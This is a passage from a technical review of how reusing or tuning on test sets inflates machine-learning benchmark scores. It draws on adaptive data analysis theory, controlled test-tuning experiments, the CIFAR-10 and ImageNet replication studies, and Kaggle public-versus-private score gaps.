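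On a test set of 1,000 items, each surviving sheet beats chance, by about 1.3 percentage points on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By the normal approximation, starting from 100 random sheets gives a final score of about 57%, and starting from 1,000 gives about 71%. Reporting only the best random sheet would give 54% and 55%, respectively. On new items, the combined answers are right half the time.

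Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability two-thirds, the attack gains at least on the order of √(K/n) if the published scores are accurate to about 1/√n. They also simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, using 4,000 of them to compute the public scores. A standard leaderboard, which rounds scores to five decimal places, reported a strongly biased result, while performance on the other 8,000 labels was no better than guessing. They propose a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

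An analyst can produce the same error without meaning to. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an analyst has n records of d measurements, all of them noise with a true average of zero. The analyst checks whether each measurement's sample average is positive or negative, gives the measurement a weight with that sign, and combines all the measurements. The true average of the combination is zero, but its expected sample average is √(2d/(πn)). With 1,000 records this is 0.25 for 100 measurements and 0.80 for 1,000, on a scale where the combination has a standard deviation of 1. Only the last step depends on earlier results, so a single round of adaptivity is enough to produce the error.

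The 2014 paper also shows how much data is needed. Answering m questions within a given tolerance by plain averages takes a sample that grows with the logarithm of m if the questions are fixed, but in proportion to m in the worst adaptive case. Adding a little random noise to each answer lowers the requirement in the adaptive case to roughly the square root of m, so ten times as many questions need about three times as much data. The proofs rely on differential privacy, a technique developed to protect people in databases, which limits how much any single record can influence an answer. If an answer barely depends on any one record, a researcher can't use it to fit the peculiarities of the sample.

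With unlimited computing time, the noisy approach could answer nearly exponentially many adaptive questions in n, the sample size. Other researchers have shown that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient method can handle more than about n² questions from someone trying to make it fail. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later tightened the estimates of how much data is needed.

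In their 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues turn these results into a procedure for reusing a test set. The researcher sends each model to a program that compares its scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two scores are close, the program only confirms this; otherwise, it returns a noisy number. A researcher can check exponentially many models in n this way, as long as the researcher overfits at most on the order of n² times. A related counting argument is that if all the answers so far fit into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible histories to guard against. Exact scores to several decimal places use far more bits than yes-or-no answers.

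Ordinary tuning lies between the fixed list and the attack. Adjusting a learning rate by hand is adaptive, but the researcher is looking for better models, not trying to extract the labels. Blum and Hardt add that analysts who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best behave much as if they were using the Ladder. The √(K/n) bound is therefore a worst case and a poor prediction of what happens in a typical search. For a grid or random search, the simpler best-of-K calculation applies.

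### Bias that validation can carry

Tuning on validation data moves the selection bias from the test score to the validation score, and noise in the validation score can still lead to a poor choice. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated this with artificial data for which they could compute the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier on each by cross-validation. The cross-validation error fell with every step of tuning, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because further tuning fitted random features of the sample.

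They then compared two versions of the same classifier on 13 real datasets. The simple version has one setting for how sensitive it is to differences in the inputs, and the flexible version has one for each input. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. Yet it was significantly better on only one dataset, and the simple version was significantly better on most. On a heart-disease dataset, the flexible version had the better tuning score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple one. The extra settings gave the tuning procedure more ways to fit noise.

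Their evaluation experiments are closer to tuning on test data. In one, they took a classifier with only two hyperparameters, chose the values once using all the data, and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those values, so the examples in each test fold had already influenced the settings. This made the error look smaller than tuning afresh inside every fold did, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points on all 13 datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on 11 of them. On the breast-cancer dataset, where the bias was largest, three competing classifiers were within about 0.2 points of each other when properly evaluated.

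Many papers using these 13 datasets had tuned on the first five splits of the data, taken the median of the five values for each hyperparameter, and used those medians on all 100 splits. Cawley and Talbot also found that this protocol lowered the error of some classifiers more than others, which can distort rankings. On the heart data, it lowered the error of kernel ridge regression by 1.0 points and that of a Gaussian process classifier by 0.3. The reduction was significantly larger for kernel ridge regression on five of the 13 datasets and significantly larger for the Gaussian process classifier on none. The methods with the noisiest tuning gained most, so the protocol hid a weakness that a fair evaluation would have exposed.

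Reused test data explain only part of this. Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison on artificial data with no overlap between the tuning and test examples, and the median protocol still overstated performance. Averaging over five splits gives better hyperparameters than someone with a single dataset could find, so the score comes from a procedure that users of the method couldn't follow. Hyperparameters copied from elsewhere can raise a score for the same reason, even if no one used the test set to choose them.

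*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) distinguishes meta-overfitting from overtuning. Meta-overfitting is the difference between the selected configuration's true error and its validation error. It is normal and does little harm to tuning, because validation scores are used only to rank configurations. Overtuning occurs when the search drops a configuration for one that has a better validation score but a higher true error. Overtuning requires meta-overfitting, which often occurs without it.

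An analysis of published records from large tuning experiments excluded the 38.5% of runs in which tuning could hardly improve on the starting configuration. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, tuning on validation data ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried. One collection of records had almost no overtuning, while two others had it in more than half of their runs. A test score obtained after tuning only on validation data is fair for the chosen model, but it can understate what the method could achieve, and by different amounts for different methods.

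## Controlled experiments on test-set tuning

To use the best-of-K formula, a reader needs to know how strongly the configurations' errors are correlated and how many configurations are good enough to have a chance of scoring highest. Results tables omit both facts, but experiments can measure the bias without them. A researcher trains many models, scores each on a validation set and a test set, and compares the model that scored best on the validation set with the one that scored best on the test set.

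### What a lucky seed is worth

The simplest search changes only the random seed. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds and scored every run on the same images. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% for the worst seed to 90.83% for the best. Picard notes that vision researchers widely accept a difference as large as the one between these two seeds as a real improvement. Another 500 runs with longer training had a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and the spread did not narrow once accuracy had levelled off. On ImageNet, Picard further trained three networks, already pretrained on large image collections, with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds were about half a point apart.

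The best-of-K formula predicts these extremes well. With a standard deviation of 0.23, the best of 10,000 runs should beat the average by about 0.9 points, and the actual gap was 0.8. For the 500 longer runs, the predicted gap is 0.6 points and the actual gap was 0.7. For the standard ImageNet network, the predicted and actual gaps are both 0.2. A researcher who keeps the seed with the best test score gains this much without improving the method. But Picard scored every run on a single set of images per benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a lucky seed's advantage would carry over to new images.

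Picard suspects that many researchers search through seeds without meaning to, because each small change to a model also changes how it trains. The major vision conferences receive over 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers favour high scores, so publication may also select lucky runs. This extrapolation is plausible, but Picard did not test it. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) found risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 papers on language processing. It recommended tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter, which is safe only if the researcher picks the seed on validation data.

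### Tuning 36,000 models both ways

Fregonara and colleagues ran the largest experiment on test tuning, published in October 2026. They wanted to know what happens to a ranking when every method in it is test-tuned, which earlier work had not isolated. For each network design, or architecture, they repeated this procedure 30 times:

1. Draw a training set at random from a pool of labelled examples, returning each example to the pool after drawing it, until the training set is as large as the pool. Some examples come up several times, and about 37% never do.
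2. Shuffle the examples that never came up and split them in half, giving a validation set and a test set of equal size.
3. Draw 30 random configurations, including the seed, and train one model with each.
4. Record every model's validation accuracy and test accuracy.
5. Find the model with the best validation accuracy and the model with the best test accuracy. The difference between their test accuracies is the gain from test tuning.

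Both choices come from the same 30 models, so the gain reflects only the rule for choosing. It can't be negative, because one of the choices is the model with the best test score. Across eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, the procedure trained 36,000 models and took about 8,000 GPU hours.

The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small artificial variant of MNIST) and three GLUE tasks. The GLUE tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Fregonara and colleagues used simple networks with 1,285 to 195,910 parameters for MNIST-1D and well-known image networks for CIFAR-10. For GLUE, they used language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, that were pretrained on large amounts of text.

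They first checked that test tuning could have an effect. Three configurations were enough for it to reliably beat validation tuning on four of the benchmarks, and about 15 were enough on CIFAR-10. They also trained models directly on the test examples, which reached accuracies of 98.9% to 100%. Test tuning closed at most 9.6% of the gap between the ordinary score and that ceiling, so it is a far weaker form of cheating than training on the test data.

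The next table gives the gains in percentage points. The standard deviations are for the validation-tuned score across the 30 runs, averaged over the eight architectures. The last column gives the standard error, calculated from the average accuracy and the size of the test set.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average gain | Smallest and largest gain | Standard deviation across runs | Standard error from the test sample alone |
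|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 2.26 | 2.07 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The average gain is only 13 of 11,040 images on CIFAR-10 and nine of 509 sentence pairs on RTE.

To see how the gains affect rankings, Fregonara and colleagues averaged each architecture's scores over its 30 runs and ranked the eight averages. They then tuned one architecture at a time on the test set while the others kept their validation-tuned scores, and finally tuned all eight on the test set. They also counted how many of the 28 pairs of architectures changed order within a single run.

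| Benchmark | Overtakes a rival when it alone is test-tuned | Overtakes a rival when all are test-tuned | Pairs that change order in a single run when all are test-tuned | Pairs ordered differently in two validation-tuned runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| RTE | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| MRPC | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
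| CoLA | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| All five | 18 of 40 | 2 of 40 | | |

Of the 40 models, 18 moved up the ranking when each was the only one tuned on the test set. On MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC, this wrongly put a model in first place. On MNIST-1D, even the third-placed network could reach first place.

When all the models were test-tuned, the leader stayed the same on every benchmark and only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. ELECTRA-small passed MobileBERT on MRPC, where it had trailed by 0.30 points, and DistilBERT passed XLNet on CoLA, where it had trailed by 0.14. Fregonara and colleagues describe test tuning as a nearly uniform upward shift. In a master's thesis of June 2026, an earlier version of the study that covered only the two image benchmarks, Fregonara concluded that consistent test tuning "does not invalidate benchmarks". In the October paper, "does not" became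 "may not".

### Run-to-run variation as a yardstick

Fregonara and colleagues call the gains small because the average gain was below the standard deviation across runs for 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were four models on MRPC and DistilBERT on RTE, whose gain was 1.25 times the standard deviation.

However, each run used a newly drawn test set, so this standard deviation includes random variation in the test examples. The last two columns of the first table are almost equal on four benchmarks, and on MNIST-1D the test sample accounts for most of the variation. The standard deviation therefore mainly reflects test-set size.

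Sampling uncertainty is a reasonable yardstick for the bias from test tuning when the aim is to estimate a model's accuracy on new sentence pairs. Testing on 509 pairs leaves an uncertainty of about two points in either direction, even without any tuning. Tuning on the test set adds an error of nearly two points, always upwards. More runs on new splits would average out the uncertainty but would not remove the bias.

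Methods on a public benchmark are all scored on the same official split, so the luck they share cancels out, and tuning on the test set can change their order only if some gain more from it than others. The largest and smallest gains differed by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on MRPC, 0.7 on CoLA, 0.8 on MNIST-1D and 1.6 on RTE. A true lead smaller than this difference can disappear even if everyone tunes on the test set with the same budget. Weaker models tended to gain more, except on CoLA. On RTE, test-set tuning narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 14.6 points to 13.0.

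The architectures in the experiment were usually further apart than that. Only eight of the 35 neighbouring pairs in the five rankings were within 0.3 points of each other, and both swaps happened among those eight. Eight pairs are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result suggests that the total of 2 in 40 was low largely because the architectures ranged from tiny networks to large ones. Papers that introduce a new method often compare it with close competitors, where the risk is greater.

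The total also describes rankings averaged over 30 different test sets, whereas a published benchmark has one. Within a single run, tuning on test data changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs, or 4% to 13%. Fregonara and colleagues compare this with the larger number of changes between two validation-tuned runs, but those runs used different training and test data, while the two rankings within a run use the same data. Comparing two separate validation-tuned searches on the same split would be fairer.

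If a pair changes order under test tuning, the test-tuned order is not necessarily wrong. The validation-tuned order is noisy too, and theory predicts that neither rule finds truly better configurations than the other when the validation and test sets are the same size. One check supports this for CIFAR-10. Fregonara and colleagues scored the chosen models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar images. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned models 86.12%. Choosing the models on CIFAR-10.1 itself gave 86.55%, so better models were available, but neither rule found them.

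Picard's results give a rough estimate of how much CIFAR-10 scores vary on a fixed split, because the images stayed the same and only the seed varied. The standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23 are close to the 0.25 that Fregonara and colleagues measured, so the gain on this benchmark is still only about half of ordinary variation. The comparison is loose because the networks differ. For the language tasks, Fregonara and colleagues give no figure for the variation on a fixed split. On MRPC, the gain equals the standard deviation across newly drawn splits, so it would exceed the fixed-split standard deviation if that were smaller. The difference may not be large, since earlier studies that Bethard cites found language models of this kind quite sensitive to their seeds.

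### What equal budgets and random search leave out

All eight architectures had the same tuning budget of 30 configurations. The experiment shows that rankings usually stay the same when all architectures are tuned equally on the test set, but it didn't test unequal budgets.

Tuning two methods with the same budget may bias their scores by different amounts. Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 tuning runs of 500 random configurations each, on ten two-class classification tasks. Meta-overfitting, the gap between the winning configuration's tuning score and its score on new data, was about two percentage points larger for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines decision trees, than for elastic net, a simple linear method. The datasets had only 500 to 5,000 examples, and the difference is an average over several performance metrics, so its exact size matters less than its direction. The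 study used validation data, but a researcher who tunes on the test set and reports the winning score would publish a score with the same kind of bias.

Random search is also the mildest way to reuse a test set, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, because it is not adaptive, meaning that it does not use earlier scores to choose the next configuration. They chose it because the published examples of test tuning they know of sample configurations independently. But tuning by hand and Bayesian optimisation are both adaptive.

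Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate the bias into a part that comes from picking the best of several noisy scores and an adaptive part that comes from using those scores to decide what to try next. According to Schneider and colleagues, they compared random search with Bayesian optimisation on 64 datasets and found that the Bayesian method produced more optimistic tuning scores. Larger validation sets reduced the first part of the bias, but the adaptive part could persist and grew with the number of configurations. The models chosen by the Bayesian method were still slightly better on new data.

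Schneider and colleagues found something similar with 250 configurations per search. Bayesian optimisation led to overtuning slightly more often than random search, but the losses were smaller. One of their two Bayesian methods chose models that did significantly better on new data than those chosen by random search, by 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the other was no different from random search. Adaptive tuning on a test set would therefore probably raise the reported score more than random search does, without making the chosen model worse. Its effect on rankings remains untested.

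Fregonara and colleagues also recorded one score per configuration, so their results don't capture the effect of selecting checkpoints on the test set. According to *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* (2026), the public code for PASO, a system that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs, had no validation set and kept the epoch with the best test score. The code for DeepCDR and DrugCell, two other prominent models in the field, did the same. PASO's published correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.745 for drugs absent from its training data. Selecting checkpoints on the test set and reporting the best of several data splits together explain the whole difference between that figure and the average under a fair procedure.

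The drug example also differs from the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, who drew their validation and test sets from the same shuffled examples. When a benchmark deliberately tests on new drugs or new kinds of molecule, tuning on the test set can exploit the peculiarities of that kind of data as well as sampling luck. The resulting gain could be larger than in the experiment, and part of it may carry over to other data of the same kind.

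### An AutoML system that searched on its own test data

Zhang and Zhao (August 2026) measured test tuning in Orcetra, their own automatic model-search (AutoML) system. They compared it with two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public datasets with a limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and the rest were ties. Orcetra's lead was highly significant in statistical tests, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵ against FLAML. These tests measure how consistently one system wins, so a bias that favours the same system on every dataset can easily produce a very low p-value.

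The comparison had two main faults. Orcetra scored every candidate model on the test set and reported the highest score, while the other systems chose their models on training data and used the test set once. Orcetra also checked the time limit only before starting a candidate and never interrupted a running one. Its median time per dataset was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

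Zhang and Zhao then re-ran the comparison on a random selection of the datasets under a corrected protocol. They chose models on a validation set taken from the training data, enforced the time limit from outside the program and gave each system the same five processor cores. On these 143 datasets, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and FLAML's rose from 11.2% to 28.0%. In direct comparisons Orcetra beat FLAML 73 times and lost 62 times, a difference well within chance, and it did no better against AutoGluon.

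That drop of 25 points combines all the corrections. To isolate the rule for choosing a model, Zhang and Zhao recorded three scores from the same Orcetra search on 104 datasets and compared each with identical scores for the other two systems:

| Orcetra's score on each dataset | Orcetra's win rate |
|---|---|
| Highest test score of any candidate | 37.5% |
| Test score of the candidate with the best validation score | 32.7% |
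| Test score of that candidate after retraining on all the training data | 40.4% |

Choosing the model on the test set raised the score by 4.8 points, or five of the 104 datasets (the difference between the first two rows). Retraining the chosen model on all the training data raised it by 7.7 points, which put the score of the model chosen on validation data above that of the model chosen on test data. The experiment by Fregonara and colleagues could not measure the loss from holding out training data for validation, because both of its choices came from models with the same training data.

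Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal computing time. The rise in FLAML's share fits that explanation, since FLAML had been at the greatest disadvantage when the systems competed for the same processors. But they estimated this effect by subtraction, and the re-run also changed the amount of training data and shortened the search. The re-run considered a median of 16 candidates, against the roughly 40 they had assumed for the original runs, so choosing on the test set may have helped more in the original runs.

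An earlier result from Zhang and Zhao is hard to reconcile with such a small effect. In a separate comparison, they ran one dataset at a time with a 30-second limit. Orcetra and FLAML used nearly the same median time, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of the 513 datasets. They take this as a sign that time cannot explain all of Orcetra's advantage, but they did not repeat the comparison under the corrected protocol, so the cause of the result is still unclear.

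They also found that choosing on the test set instead of the validation set raised the reported accuracy by 0.27 points on average across 79 classification datasets. The gain was zero on two thirds of the datasets and as high as 3.25 points on one. On the 58 datasets where they could track the gain during the search, it grew from 0.11 points after two candidates to 0.27 after 80, with small dips along the way.

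The bound for independent errors was 1.30 points. Shared test examples explain part of the difference. The baselines also differ, because the bound applies to the winner's lead over an average candidate, while Zhang and Zhao measured its lead over the candidate chosen by validation, which is normally better than average.

A gain of 0.27 points is larger than Orcetra's median lead on classification in the original comparison, which was only 0.10 points over the better of its two rivals. Zhang and Zhao counted a tie only when scores differed by less than a millionth, so a tiny advantage was enough to turn a near-tie into a win. A bias that barely changes average accuracy can therefore have a much larger effect on win rates.

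The preprint is unfinished. It has placeholders for three figures, with notes that the corrected run is still in progress, and the number of datasets varies between results. The comparison of rules within a single search has a sound design, but the exact percentages may change when the run finishes.

### One test-tuned model among ordinary rivals

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, tested one-sided tuning on the 22 ADMET leaderboards, each of which covers one drug property. Each test set contains a fifth of the molecules, and the data is split by chemical core so that the test molecules differ from the training molecules.

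Koleiev and colleagues used standard methods to build two versions of a model for each property. For one version, they chose the input features and then the hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training data. For the other, they ran the same two steps on the test data. The models tuned on training data reached the top three on two leaderboards, while those tuned on test data did so on ten and ranked first on five of them.

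| Property | Measure | Honest score and rank | Test-tuned score and rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | AUROC | 0.860, 16th | 0.942, 2nd |
| Genetic mutations (Ames test) | AUROC | 0.842, 10th | 0.872, 1st |
| Clearance by liver microsomes | Rank correlation | 0.554, 14th | 0.631, 1st |
| Bioavailability | AUROC | 0.674, 21st | 0.715, 21st |
| Volume of distribution | Rank correlation | 0.495, 11th | 0.491, 13th |

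AUROC measures how well a model separates two classes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Test tuning improved the rank on 15 of the 22 properties, left it unchanged on six and worsened it on one. Tuning could worsen a score because the search did not simply keep the model with the highest final test score, so the experiment probably understates how much someone determined to cheat could gain.

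The honest figures also depend on test results, although this affects them far less than tuning directly on the test data would. Koleiev and colleagues report the best rank among three versions of each model, before and after each stage of tuning, and a rank depends on the test score. They also skipped the hyperparameter search when a model already led its leaderboard. For one property, their table lists a lower test-tuned score with a better rank, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Some of the researchers work at Receptor.AI, a drug-discovery company, and they present its models as an example of proper development, which gives them an interest in showing that the leaderboards are unreliable.

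When Koleiev and colleagues audited existing entries, they found the same fault arising by accident. The code for two models by the same developer, GradientBoost and XGBoost, randomly split the full dataset again before tuning, so the validation sets included some official test molecules. After they corrected the split, GradientBoost dropped from first to third on one leaderboard and XGBoost from second to eighth on another.

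Koleiev and colleagues checked ten leading models, and only three passed every stage. Four failed because the code was missing or would not run, and the pre-training data for MiniMol, a large model, included close or exact copies of test molecules. Yet MapLight, a sound model, was in the top three on 17 leaderboards, more than the deliberately test-tuned models. Koleiev and colleagues reason that a single method that works this well across so many properties probably does so because it is well designed.

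Small differences in score can separate neighbouring ranks on these leaderboards. On intestinal absorption, for example, the model tuned without test data led with an AUROC of 0.994, and test tuning raised it to 0.995. Koleiev and colleagues did no significance tests on the rankings. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* describes a more demanding design for the same 22 datasets, with ten splits of the molecules and five seeds, because the choice of split and seed can change the differences between methods.

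### Where the experiments agree

All three studies that compare tuning with and without the test set show that test-set tuning gives a model an unfair advantage over rivals tuned without it. They differ in how much this advantage matters, largely because they use different test sets and competitors. Test-set tuning moved almost half of the models up a ranking of eight in Fregonara and colleagues' study, took some models from the middle of the ADMET leaderboards to the top, and decided the result on about one dataset in twenty in Zhang and Zhao's re-run.

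The two studies that measured the gain in accuracy found that it was between about half and one standard error of a single test score when random search did the tuning and the validation and test data were alike. Zhang and Zhao's average and the CIFAR-10 result are near the lower end of that range, and the small language tasks are near the upper end. The range is one to two points for a test set of 500 examples and an accuracy of 70%, and 0.1 to 0.2 points for 10,000 examples and 95%. It doesn't apply to the ADMET results, where the test molecules differ from the training molecules and the search was adaptive.

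Tuning on the test set often brings no gain, usually because the same configuration scores best on both the validation and test sets. Fregonara and colleagues saw no gain in 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10, 41% on MNIST-1D and 13% on MRPC, and in over 90% of those cases both selection rules had picked the same configuration. This is one reason actual gains fall so far below the independent-error bound. A good configuration usually does well on both sets, and only a few others come close enough for chance to determine which scores best.

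Only Fregonara and colleagues provide evidence that method rankings hold when all methods are tuned on the test set. Zhang and Zhao tuned just one of the competing methods on the test set, as did Koleiev and colleagues, and Picard did not compare methods.

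## Evidence from new test sets, competitions and leaderboards

The controlled experiments allowed each method a few dozen tries on a test set, but well-known benchmarks have been used far more. Moritz Hardt, in the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, puts the number of papers with CIFAR-10 results above 15,000, not counting the many evaluations behind each paper. Nobody can repeat all that testing under controlled conditions, but researchers can check whether the scores hold up on data that nobody has tuned on.

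### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 unused pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original dataset, and two graduate students on the team did the labelling that paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they gathered Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, picked out the photographs that showed the right object, and the final set has 10,000 of them. They compared this set with ImageNet's validation images because most papers developed and tested their models on those.

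Every model the team scored did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models barely changed, as a selection of them shows:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
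| CIFAR-10 | Random features (no neural network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

An earlier version of the study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), found accuracy drops of 4 to 10 points, with smaller drops for newer models.

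Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts. The adaptivity gap is how far tuning on the original test set raised the score above the model's true accuracy. The distribution gap is the difference in true accuracy between the original kind of data and the new kind. The third part is sampling error in the new score. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point at 95% confidence and two points at 99.99%, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

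To choose between the other two, they compared models from different years. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning had caused the drop, gains on the original test set should have been smaller on the new one. Instead, each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

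The 11-point drop is also too large to come from picking the best of any realistic list of fixed models. A score of 75% on 50,000 images has a standard error of 0.19 points, so the drop is almost 60 standard errors. In the paired experiments, tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set gained 0.12 points.

Recht and colleagues also showed directly that small differences in how people choose the images can change accuracy by this much. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. The sets differed only in how often workers had selected each image as a good example of its class. Workers selected the original images 71% of the time.

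| How the images were chosen | Average selection rate | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection rate of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The 14-point difference between the first and last rows is as large as the whole accuracy range of the convolutional networks Recht and colleagues tested, leaving out AlexNet and a few of similar accuracy. But the main result comes from the test set in the first row, whose selection rate is almost the same as the original's, so the selection rate doesn't explain the main drop. They only conjecture that small differences in the labelling process made the new images harder, and they attribute the drop to a distribution gap largely by ruling out other explanations.

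They also give a simple model of how harder images could lower every score and leave the order alone. Suppose each image has a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a model with skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over all images, the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

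If the new images have a higher μ and the same σ, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every model. The ranking then stays the same, but weaker models lose more points than models near 100%. Lowering that number by 0.45 predicts the new accuracies of all seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main table to within half a point. The predicted accuracy is 95.5% for the best model, which matches its actual score, and 73.0% for the random features model, which scored 73.1%.

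A uniform rise in difficulty produces the figure of 1.7, so it does not show that newer models cope better with new images. The evidence against overfitting is that the newer models show no extra loss beyond this uniform shift. On ImageNet, a shift of 0.34 fits all eight listed models to within about one point. The best of them scored 0.7 points less than predicted, which is within its margin of error.

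This test could not detect overfitting if years of reuse had raised every model's score by about the same amount, because the drop would look the same as one caused by harder images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that settling the question probably requires a test set drawn at random from the same data as the old one, which neither benchmark has.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

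Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has many such pairs of test sets. It randomly divides a competition's test examples into a public and a private part and releases them all without labels, so contestants can't tell which part an example belongs to. They submit predictions as often as the rules allow and see only their public score until the end, when Kaggle releases the private scores that decide the winners. Because the division is random, neither part should be harder, and a public score that is consistently higher than the private one suggests overfitting to the public part.

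Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, in three passes:

1. They plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. In 33 of the 34 competitions the trend line was close to equality, so progress on the public part was real progress.
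2. They repeated this for the tenth of submissions with the best public scores, which had the most opportunity to overfit. In the four busiest competitions, two trend lines still matched. In a third, public scores overstated private ones by about a point, and in the fourth they understated them by about as much.
3. For each submission they calculated how often a random division of its right and wrong answers would produce a gap as large as the real one. Improbably large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common in the top tenth and least common among teams' first submissions.

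The third pass shows the pattern that overfitting would produce. Roelofs and colleagues still interpret it cautiously, because even a tiny gap is statistically significant with nearly 200,000 test examples, and because many contestants use the same software, so their gaps cluster. They conclude that some mild overfitting may have happened but that it usually accounted for less than one point of accuracy. The busiest competition had 35,247 submissions.

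A competition's average gap across all its submissions was usually between −2 and +2 points, and was negative as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, all with unusual test sets. The largest gap was in a contest to detect floor surfaces with a robot, where the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not a clean random split. Another test set had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public part of 90 examples, and two had private parts of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues therefore suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, but say a firm recommendation needs wider study. The 86 competitions with other scoring rules looked similar, though the public records lacked the data to calculate error bars for them.

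This is the most direct evidence that heavy reuse of a large test set does little harm, but it comes from favourable conditions. A contestant who overfits to the public part of the test set loses places in the final ranking, whereas a researcher who tunes on a benchmark's only test set is never scored on separate data. Many research datasets also have far fewer than 10,000 examples. The graph-learning set MUTAG, with 188 molecules, is closer in size to the competitions that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as outliers.

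They also chose not to study changes in rank, since contestants with nearly equal scores will swap places by chance. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one change in rank, from a Kaggle contest with close to 2,000 participants on detecting the Higgs boson. The team that led on the public part finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its results peak sharply on the public data but not on the private data.

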